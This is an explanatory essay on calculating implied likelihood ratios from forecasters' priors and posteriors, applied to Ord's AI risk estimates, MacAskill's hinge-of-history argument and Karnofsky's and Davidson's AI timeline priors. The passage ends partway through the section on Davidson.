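# The strength of evidence implied by published AI forecasts

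## What is an implied likelihood ratio, and how is it calculated?

An implied likelihood ratio measures how strong a forecaster must think the evidence for a claim is. It is calculated from the probability the forecaster gave the claim before taking the evidence into account (the prior) and the probability they gave it afterwards (the posterior).

People who write about artificial intelligence fairly often publish posterior probabilities, such as the probability that AI will match human workers by a certain year or cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Some also give the probability they started with. If someone starts at 1 in 1,000 and finishes at 1 in 10, the evidence in between must be about 111 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Few forecasters state this ratio, but readers can calculate it from the two probabilities and then judge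 whether the evidence the forecaster cites is that strong.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and 90% gives 9 to 1.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. If there is one sick person for every four healthy ones, then out of 100 people, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of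 the 80 healthy will test positive. A positive result therefore raises the odds of being sick from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%.

The general rule takes three lines. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' theorem, which Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay of 1764 made known, gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and the same theorem holds for the claim's negation:

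P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) / P(E)

Divide the first line by the second. P(E) cancels, which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The cancellation is a stroke of luck for anyone studying forecasts. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence turning up, and nobody has a sensible estimate of that when the evidence is "everything known about AI". The odds form does without it. Rearranged, the rule gives the quantity this subject is about:

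implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds.

For the patient, the odds after the test (3/4) divided by the odds before it (1/4) give a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who knew only that the doctor had gone from 20% to 43% could work out how strong the evidence from the test must be without seeing the test's error rates.

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good recalls that Turing called posterior odds divided by prior odds the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Good adds that this name and "likelihood ratio" emphasise opposite sides of the same equation. Likelihood ratios are much older than Turing's term; *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces them to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. A statistician usually knows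 the likelihoods and uses them to calculate the posterior. With a published forecast, only the prior and posterior odds are available, so the likelihood ratio is calculated from them.

### Ord's 1 in 100 and 1 in 10

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord surveyed the threats to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that the book includes a table of Ord's personal estimates of the chance that various threats will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, an estimate that starts from what experts expect of AI this century. Ord then imagines a more sceptical reader who puts the risk at 1 in 100, and remarks that the two numbers are "not so far apart" from an informational perspective.

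That is a claim about a likelihood ratio, which can be calculated from Ord's two probabilities. A probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. Dividing 1/9 by 1/99 gives a likelihood ratio of 11. (This figure is my calculation, not a quotation from the book.) Evidence 11 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move the sceptic from 1 in 100 to Ord's 1 in 10.

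Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 and n bits are a ratio of 2 to the power n. A ratio of 11 is about 3.5 bits. A positive result from Yudkowsky's rather poor medical test supplies 1.6 bits, so two positives with independent errors would supply 3.2 bits, almost as much as a ratio of 11. Ord seems to be merely stating the facts here, since 3.5 bits is a small gap for a question on which people's opinions differ by orders of magnitude.

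Bits also turn multiplication into addition, because they measure evidence on a logarithmic scale. Each new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds or subtracts one, wherever the forecaster started. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good gives the rule as initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. Turing's unit was the deciban, which is about a third of a bit and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4. Good describes it as roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

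Arbital's *Bayes' rule* shows that the difference between two probabilities is a poor guide to the evidence needed to move from one to the other. The steps from 11% down to 10% and from 1% down to one in a million each cover about one percentage point, but the first takes about 0.15 bits of evidence and the second about 13.3.

The ratio of 11 is imprecise, because Ord says the table's numbers show the right order of magnitude but could easily be three times too high or too low. Starting from 1 in 100, the ratio would be 3.4 if the 1 in 10 were really 1 in 30, and 42 if it were 3 in 10. More importantly, the 1 in 100 is an imagined sceptic's figure, which Ord never offers as a prior. The 11 therefore measures how far apart two opinions are, and it would be a mistake to report it as the strength of the evidence that persuaded Ord.

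### Why the calculation needs odds

It is tempting to skip the odds and divide the probabilities. Ten per cent over one per cent is 10, which is close enough to 11 for most purposes. The shortcut works because a small probability and its odds are nearly the same number. But the exact relation, for a prior p and a posterior q, is

likelihood ratio = (q / p) × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

and the last factor grows quickly once q passes about 10%. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the probability by 50 and the odds by 99. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the probability by 1.8 and the odds by 9. Going from 90% to 99% hardly changes the probability, yet it takes a likelihood ratio of 11, exactly what it takes to get from 1% to 10%.

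Mortality figures show why the likelihood ratio is calculated by dividing odds rather than probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) considers a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000, whose chance of dying that year was 0.87%. For someone aged 75 or over, the chance was 8.2%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 9.4, and the ratio of the corresponding odds is about 10.1. About 57% of those who died that year were 75 or over, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 10, which matches the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the probabilities instead compares people who died with the whole population, including those who died.

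The gap is slight in that example, but the shortcut fails at higher probabilities. No evidence can more than double a probability of 50%, so a confession and a rumour would get almost the same ratio of probabilities. Good raises a related objection to measuring evidence by subtraction. Adding 1/4 to a probability of 1/2 gives 3/4, and adding it to 3/4 gives certainty, but adding it to 0.9 gives 1.15, which is impossible. Odds have no upper limit, so no finite amount of evidence can take a forecaster to certainty, and no evidence can change a forecast that starts at exactly 0% or 100%.

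### From priors to posteriors

The table gives the implied likelihood ratio for some common starting and finishing points, with the equivalent in bits.

| Prior | Posterior 1% | Posterior 10% | Posterior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,101 (13.3 bits) | 111,111 (16.8 bits) | 999,999 (19.9 bits) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 (3.3 bits) | 111 (6.8 bits) | 999 (10.0 bits) |
| 1% | 1 (0 bits) | 11 (3.5 bits) | 99 (6.6 bits) |
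| 10% | 1/11 (−3.5 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 9 (3.2 bits) |

A ratio of 1 means the evidence made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it counted against the claim. The ratios for successive updates multiply. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1% takes a ratio of 10.1, and going from 1% to 10% takes a ratio of 11, so the whole change takes the ratio of 111 shown in the table.

Most of the variation in the implied likelihood ratio comes from the prior. Raising the posterior from 10% to 50%, which most people would consider a large change of mind, multiplies the required evidence by 9, while lowering the prior from 1% to one in a million multiplies it by about 10,000. An argument that a forecaster needs extremely strong evidence is therefore much more likely to succeed by defending a very low prior than by objecting to the posterior.

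A large ratio does not guarantee a high probability. *Prediction and Odds* (2022), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, but a patient who has them still has only a 0.066% chance of having the disease. A second sign, fingers that reach unusually far around the wrist, has a ratio of 9. A patient with both signs has a combined ratio of 90, but still only about a 0.6% chance of having the disease. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the signs are independent, both among people who have the disease and among those who do not.

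### What the claim is up against

A likelihood ratio compares a claim with a rival, so the same data can be strong evidence for the claim against one rival and weak evidence against another. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) gives an example in which 30 of 50 dropped slices of toast land butter side down. These data favor the hypothesis that toast tends to land butter side down over the hypothesis of no bias by a factor of only 1.6, but over the hypothesis that it tends to land butter side up by a factor of nearly 10.

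For a forecast, the rival hypothesis is that the claim is false, which covers many different futures. The claim itself may cover several too. When either side combines more specific hypotheses, the ratio is usually called a Bayes factor, and its size depends on how much weight each hypothesis gets. In Good's list of properties, the factor for a combined claim is the average of the factors for its parts, weighted by each part's share of the claim's prior probability. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by two routes. The first has nine tenths of the prior probability, and the evidence has no bearing on it, so its factor is 1. The second has the remaining tenth and a factor of 101. The weighted average is 11. A factor of 11 for each route would give the same overall factor, but a critic would ask very different questions about it.

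Those weights are a matter of judgment, and statisticians who work with Bayes factors worry about them. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, still finds the method useful, but only when the analyst understands the models and trusts the prior and the approximations. AI forecasters rarely publish the weights inside their claims, and the division gives only the overall likelihood ratio, without a breakdown.

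### Three conditions

Any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 give an implied likelihood ratio. The ratio measures the strength of evidence only if both probabilities concern the same proposition, the prior does not already account for the evidence, and the forecaster updated coherently.

Published AI risks look so alike that it is easy to compare forecasts of different propositions by mistake. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The horizon is ten years, as in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Comparing 10% with Ord's 1 in 10 from 2020 gives a ratio of 1, which would imply that six years of AI progress provided no net evidence. But Ord's figure covers a century. Spreading it evenly over ten decades,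 purely for illustration, gives a comparable starting point of 1% and a ratio of 11. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave people alive, so the starting point for extinction alone should be lower still. Because the forecasts come from different people, even a perfectly matched pair would measure their disagreement rather than a change in either person's view. Forecasters can also use the same term for different propositions. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI, while others use it for existential risks of every kind.

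The second condition is that the evidence being assessed must not already be included in the prior. Good describes the difficulty of separating the two in a criminal trial, where the accused might start as a random person in the world or as a random resident of the village where the crime took place. Suppose the jury ends at even odds. The implied ratio is about 8 billion if the starting population is the world's 8 billion people, and 499 if it is a village of 500. Both are correct, because the accused's address is part of the evidence in the first calculation and part of the prior in the second. It would be an error, however, to compare the 499 with a list of evidence that includes the address. The same error is easy to make when a forecaster's "prior" for AI already reflects the last few years of progress, because the implied ratio then covers only later evidence.

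The posterior also has a cut-off, since Ord's 1 in 10 reflects what Ord knew when writing the book. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now". The evidence behind the 2020 figure doesn't include whatever prompted that remark.

The third condition, coherent updating, requires a forecaster who learns E for certain, and nothing else, to adopt the probability they had already assigned to the claim on the supposition that E is true. This principle is called conditioning. It goes beyond Bayes' rule, which only relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a version, due to Richard Jeffrey, for uncertain evidence. Suppose a smudged report leaves Yudkowsky's doctor only 80% sure that the test was positive. The doctor should then average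 the two possible posteriors, 43% for a positive result and about 3% for a negative one, with weights of 80% and 20%. That gives 35%, and an implied ratio of about 2.2. The doctor has made no mistake, and 2.2 is the correct ratio for the smudged report, but the ratio for the test itself is still 3.

Forecasters may also change their probabilities without conditioning at all, for example by moving towards their colleagues or deciding that their old prior was silly. Or they may never have calculated the posterior from the prior. According to Good, it might often be easier to judge the final odds directly than to compute them, but he advised people who do so to judge the pieces of evidence separately as well and check that everything agrees. Without such a check, the prior and posterior can be two separate guesses, and their quotient measures only how far apart the guesses are.

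## How strong must evidence be to show that we live at the most influential time in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive, and that the descendants of those who survived them could spread through the galaxy, but he gave almost no argument for this. The fullest published use of the method is MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020 working paper; book chapter 2022), in which he goes through the arguments for and against Parfit's claim and concludes that it is quite unlikely to be true.

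William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, asks how influential our time is because the answer bears on whether people who care about the very long run should spend their money now or invest it. Money invested at a real return of 5% grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so perhaps they should invest now and leave the spending to their successors. Spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good. He therefore measures a person's influence at a given time by the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. The claim he examines is that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, which he suggests reading as being in the top million.

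He knows of two views that would support it. The Time of Perils view, which Ord's *The Precipice* defends at length, is that humanity can now destroy itself and has not yet learned to prevent this, but that the danger will pass within a few centuries. The Value Lock-In view is that some technology will soon let the people or machines in control fix their values for the rest of time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version, in which the technology is AI far more capable than humans.

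### The factor of 10 million

MacAskill takes the prior from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there are N people in total, the chance of being among the m most influential is m/N. The same calculation applies to any other superlative. For example, before looking at the evidence, a resident of Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people.

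The prior is very low because N is so large. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even a billion people per century would add up to 10,000 trillion. Settling a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way would bring the total to a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be 1 in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill also considers a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people, for which the prior is still 1 in 100 million.

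To get from there to 1 in 10, he says, one would need a Bayes factor of 10 million. Dividing the odds instead of the probabilities gives 11.1 million, and nothing hangs on the difference. (A footnote in the chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That is the posterior odds, which here would be 1/9. The slip does not affect the 10 million.)

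For comparison, MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive" on the usual scale. The arguments for the two views are informal. They concern the future, so they don't rest on data, and they mostly don't extrapolate trends or appeal to well-understood mechanisms. Few outside critics had examined them in depth. MacAskill finds it hard to see why they should get much more weight than the trial, let alone three million times as much.

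"Three million times" makes the requirement sound harder to meet than it is. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would meet it, and so would four independent pieces of "decisive" evidence (calculated here). In bits, the trial supplies 1.6 of the 23.4 needed. That is still a lot of evidence to get from arguments about the far future, which tend to share premises and so are not independent. But MacAskill never estimates how strong the arguments in the books are. He says that assessing them at length is not the purpose of the chapter, and he doubts them because of the kind of arguments they are.

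### Why the claim is "fishy"

A claim with a tiny prior can still be believable. Someone who watches a pack of cards they think was shuffled being dealt face up rightly believes the sequence they see, even though its prior probability was about 1 in 10^68. A perfectly ordered sequence, from the two to the ace of each suit, has the same prior, but the sensible conclusion on seeing it is that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when some alternative that is not wildly improbable would make the same observation likely.

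For the hinge of history, the alternative is that we have reasoned badly. His argument compares two products:

P(reasoning poorly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning poorly)

P(reasoning well) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning well)

and holds that the upper one is far larger. People notice what is going on around them more readily than what will matter in a thousand years. Those who want the world to take extinction seriously also have a motive to find the risk high. And earlier generations have made the same mistake. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

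*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), the blog post from which the paper grew, estimates how strong our evidence is. If we were living at the most influential time, we would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, so the probability of such evidence is about 1. If we were not, MacAskill puts the probability at perhaps 0.01, which would be right if people in just one of the past hundred centuries had evidence that seemed as strong. He considers this figure generous to the claim that we are, because the Reformation, the birth of several religions, the industrial revolution and two world wars could also have seemed like such evidence at the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100.

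This estimates a likelihood ratio directly instead of working backwards from a posterior. No evidence can have a probability above 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. For a ratio of 10 million, people who are not at the hinge would have to come across evidence this good no more than once in 10 million tries. The estimate's weak point is that it describes the evidence as "seems like the hinge", which covers both Li Si's advice and the existence of weapons that could kill everyone. More specific evidence might have a much lower false-alarm rate than 1 in 100, although Li Si could have cited specific evidence too.

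### Lewis divides MacAskill's own numbers

MacAskill does not give his own posterior in the paper. Gregory Lewis, who does a lot of forecasting, pressed him for it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments under *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (Shlegeris, 2020). Taking the paper at face value, Lewis reasoned that a prior of 1 in 100 million and a Bayes factor below 100 give a posterior of at most 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts that posterior must think a colleague's estimate of 0.1% is too high by a factor of 1,000, which is as large a difference in odds as that between 1% and 91%. Lewis doubted that MacAskill believed this.

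MacAskill replied that his estimate was around 0.1%, and pointed to a note in the 2019 post with a range of 0.1% to 1%, described there as "very made-up and very unstable".

Lewis calculated that raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 0.1% requires a likelihood ratio of roughly 100,000. If the arguments about risk provide a likelihood ratio of less than 100, something else must supply a factor of more than 1,000.

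MacAskill answered that we live very early in history, on a single planet, at a time of very fast economic growth. The chapter gives reasons why each might matter. While civilisation is small, any one person's resources are a larger share of the whole, and people on one planet can talk to each other almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system takes four years. He finds the argument from growth strongest. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would end up producing 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours can only be a brief episode. Anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such an episode should put at least 10% on it falling within our 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives 0.1% for this one. MacAskill doesn't do this last calculation,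 but the result matches his posterior.

Lewis was not satisfied, because the paper introduces these considerations with caveats and calls them far from watertight, which is not how people normally describe evidence worth a factor of 1,000. The considerations are also informal. If informal arguments about growth and planets can move someone more than halfway from an astronomically small prior to a respectable probability, it is odd to be sure that informal arguments about AI can't move them the rest of the way. I think this is Lewis's best point, because it removes the main reason the paper gives for capping the strength of the arguments about risk.

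He also accused MacAskill of something close to a bait-and-switch. People who argue about the dangers of AI start from the knowledge that humanity lives on one planet and that history is young. MacAskill removed those facts, observed that the prior had become astronomically small, and then complained that the arguments about AI could not overcome it on their own. MacAskill thought the charge was not totally fair. Some people conclude from our apparent importance that we probably live in a computer simulation, and he said that this inference works only for someone who has noticed how improbable it is to be living on a single planet.

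### Moving earliness into the prior

Both men could agree on one thing, which another commenter, Lukas, spelled out: it shouldn't matter whether a fact goes into the prior or into the evidence, provided it goes in once. The algebra is short. Suppose N people will ever live, h of them count as the most influential, and e of them count as early. Self-sampling gives a prior of h/N for being influential and e/N for being early. By Bayes' theorem,

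P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × (h/N) / (e/N) = P(early | influential) × h/e.

N cancels out, so the huge number of future people, which made the prior so small, makes no difference for anyone who knows that they are early.

With MacAskill's top million and the roughly 100 billion people born so far, h/e is 1 in 100,000, which is the highest probability that earliness alone can justify. If a hundred trillion people are to come, earliness can multiply the odds by up to 1,000, which happens to be Lewis's missing factor. If a trillion trillion are to come, it can multiply them by up to 10^13, but the highest probability is still 1 in 100,000. (These figures are this report's own calculations.) A huge factor for earliness is therefore not absurd, because it mostly undoes a huge penalty that the prior imposed for the same reason. Shlegeris argues that if a tenth of all humans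 so far are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, so most of the fishiness comes from being early.

The same reasoning leads to a problem that Lewis only touched on. About 8 billion people are alive now. Even if they included all of the million most influential people in history, a randomly chosen living person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one. MacAskill's 0.1% is eight times that. Facts about our era can't justify the higher figure, because they apply equally to all 8 billion people. Justifying it would take evidence about particular people, and MacAskill mentions some elsewhere, namely that few people try to influence the long-run future at all.

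More likely, the 0.1% belongs to a different claim. MacAskill first gave it in the 2019 post, where the claim was about the most influential century and the prior was 1 in 100,000. That prior and posterior give a ratio of between 100 and about 1,000 (calculated here), and the lower figure agrees with his direct estimate. When the paper switched from centuries to people, the prior fell a thousandfold but the posterior did not change. Lewis correctly divided two numbers that MacAskill stood by to get 100,000, but at least part of that ratio comes from the switch to people.

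Lewis also noticed how little the posterior depends on the prior. Two priors mentioned in the paper, 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million trillion, differ by a factor of 10 billion. If the estimate is 0.1% to 1% under either prior, it is very unlikely to have come from updating on that prior. Lewis proposed treating the base rate as one reason to lower an overall judgment, instead of framing the whole discussion around it, and MacAskill agreed.

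### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord had already challenged the prior in a comment on the 2019 post. He granted that if the prior was right, the evidence probably couldn't be strong enough to overcome it. But he argued that extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, so the chance of either happening at a given time should fall over time instead of staying level across billions of years.

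Suppose that a decisive event has the same unknown chance p of happening in every period, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. The probability of getting through n periods without the event is the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of getting through n periods and then having the event in the next one is the average of p(1 − p)^n, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the event comes next, given that it hasn't come yet:

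1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a starting distribution that favours values of p near 0 and 1, which roughly halves that chance. He also thinks time is better measured in human lives than in years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred distribution. Getting from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.1 (calculated here), which is weaker evidence than a barely significant trial provides.

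But this prior makes our own past very surprising. It implies that however long we have gone without the event, there is about a 90% chance of it happening within a further period nine times as long. The probability of 2,000 centuries passing without it is 1 in 2,001. Ord admitted that this counts against the prior, though he did not think it quite ruled it out. On a rival model in which such events are extremely rare, an uneventful past is almost certain, so our past favours that model by about 2,000 to 1. MacAskill argued similarly that 2,000 uneventful centuries should push anyone unsure of the starting distribution towards one with a very low chance per century. Counting by lives instead of centuries makes the past less surprising, since about 20 uneventful periods have a probability of 1 in 21. The result therefore depends heavily on how the periods are defined.

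MacAskill also objected that the rule's answer changes with the starting date, which could be the first computer, the first city or the first mammal, and that its probabilities don't sum to 1. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, yet the rule gives 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, a total of 3/4. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives in a population of known size. He meant it for events like extinction, where the total is unknown and one occurrence prevents any others. That is a fair answer, but it means he and MacAskill were setting priors for different propositions. Ord connects the two by arguing that if humanity did end next century, nobody would be surprised to learn that this century or the next had been the most influential. He also objects to a uniform prior because it implies, before anyone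 has examined evidence about weapons or viruses, that extinction or lock-in next century is almost impossible.

MacAskill sets Ord's proposal aside in a footnote to the chapter, as a "red herring". He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but wants to count the reasons for this as evidence.

### How much future does the claim include?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to MacAskill's version of the claim. Parfit's hinge is a period when humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version requires there to be an astronomical number of future people, so it can be true only if humanity survives. Someone who knew it to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, which is the opposite of what Parfit had in mind.

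Mogensen shows that an astronomical expected number of future people does not justify a tiny prior if the actual number may be small. Let N now be the number of people, in millions, who are alive or still to come. For each possible value of N, self-sampling gives a chance of 1/N of being in the top million among them. The overall prior is the average of these chances, E(1/N). Using 1/E(N) instead is a mistake, and can give a far smaller number. If humanity has an even chance of lasting 10 centuries or a million centuries, the expected number of centuries is about 500,000, but the prior for a given century being the most influential is about 5%, almost all of which comes from the 10-century case.

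In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That alone makes the prior at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than 1 in a million trillion.

The mathematics is right, but anyone who gets the 10% from reading about engineered pathogens has already included the evidence for the Time of Perils in the prior and can't count it again. The extra probability also comes from worlds in which the future is short. The prior is as small as ever for a future of a trillion trillion people, and MacAskill said in a later edit to the 2019 post that he meant the combined claim that this is the most influential century and an enormous future lies ahead. He and Mogensen disagree about which claim matters for action. Mogensen has the stronger argument where extinction is concerned, because people are trying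 to influence whether the long future happens at all.

Mogensen also points out that MacAskill himself accepts a striking claim about the present, that we have more influence than anyone before us. MacAskill needs this claim for his other argument against our living at the most influential time, which is that influence has been rising and so later people will have more of it than we do. Under self-sampling, this claim should also start with a low prior. Using Ord's 2,000 centuries, the prior is 1 in 2,000, and reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 1,999 (calculated here). MacAskill overcomes that prior by observing that educated Europeans in 1600 believed in werewolves, had no modern science and approved of slavery. These are good reasons even without a randomised trial.

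In *Prior probability of this being the most important century*, Vasco Grilo uses Mogensen's formula to calculate a prior. Grilo assumes that a century's chance of being the most important is proportional to its share of all the computation, in brains or machines, that can make lives better or worse. That share could be anywhere from a tiny minimum a up to 1, and Grilo gives it a loguniform distribution, which treats every tenfold range as equally likely. The average of this distribution is close to 1/ln(1/a). With at least 10^54 possible future lives and fewer than 10^10 this century, the prior is just under 0.987%. Taking the reciprocal of a conservative expected number of lives would have given a prior of 10^-18.

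A prior of nearly 1% is far higher than 1 in 100 million, but nine tenths of it comes from cases in which this century contains more than a tenth of everything that will ever matter (this report's calculation). Like Mogensen's prior, it is mostly the probability that history is short and this century is important within it.

### Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a 15–30% chance that this is the "most important century". He openly puts most of the disputed facts into the prior. He starts with the sceptic's arithmetic. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million.

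Karnofsky then adjusts for how early in civilisation's history we live. Human civilisation is about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and explored the solar system. He finds it reasonable to think that it will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or that it has a 10% chance of doing so within the next 100. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch. He describes this as "still ~100x off" his own estimate.

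The gap is wider in odds. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a likelihood ratio of 176, and going to 30% takes 428 (calculated here). The 176 is the better figure to use, because the ends of Karnofsky's range belong to different claims and the prior of 1 in 1,000 applies to the stronger one. He gives a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific progress is developed this century, at least a 50% chance that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least a further 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build the galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the weaker claim, which includes the first two steps, and 17% for the stronger claim, which includes all three. *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* describes the stronger claim as the most important century of all time for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

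The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to reach a posterior of 10% from each starting point. MacAskill published rounded versions of two of these ratios, 10 million for the second row and 10,000 for the third. The others are calculated here. The claims differ from row to row, so the ratios reflect each author's whole set-up, including what the author counted as background.

| Starting point | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
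|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| MacAskill, top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11.1 million |
| MacAskill's 2019 post, most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 |
| Mogensen, 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 |
| Karnofsky, adjusted for earliness | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
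| Grilo, share of all computation | 0.987% | 11.1 |
| Ord, counting lives | 5% | 2.1 |

Karnofsky's general objection to the very low priors is that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. But even a good rule for judging rare events will mislead some of the people who experience one. For example, a doctor can be right to doubt a positive test for a rare disease, even though some patients who test positive have it. The objection succeeds against a prior so low that no evidence anyone could realistically collect would overcome it, and 1 in a million trillion may well be that low.

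On the claim about centuries, MacAskill and Karnofsky are closer than their priors suggest. MacAskill's posterior of 0.1%, which allows for how early we live in history, our living on a single planet and fast growth, equals Karnofsky's prior. Karnofsky still needs evidence that supplies a factor of 176. He mentions economic growth as a further reason to think this century unusual, but most of that factor has to come from evidence about when AI will transform the world and what will happen when it does.

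## What evidence do forecasts of when transformative AI arrives imply?

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant PASTA, his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Unlike most timeline forecasts, his comes with a prior, so a reader can divide the forecast's odds by the prior odds to get a likelihood ratio. The prior is from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Neither man published a likelihood ratio, so the ratios below are calculated from their probabilities.

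### How Davidson builds the prior

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research. Once a year, this person hears how much time, labour and computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year.

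Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to extinction, is the obvious tool for forecasting AGI, but it gives implausibly high odds for the field's first years. The rule treats each year as a trial that might have produced AGI. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%. The same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

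Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's fixed starting point with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

- the first-trial probability p, which is the chance of success on the very first trial;
- the number of virtual successes v, which are imaginary past successes that control how fast failures lower the estimate;
- the start date, before which the absence of AGI tells us very little;
- the definition of a trial.

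After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n/v).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) shows how the number of virtual successes, v, affects a forecast. If the estimated chance of success per trial starts at 1 in 100 and 100 trials then fail, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success but only to 1 in 110 with ten, because ten represents more confidence in the starting estimate. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

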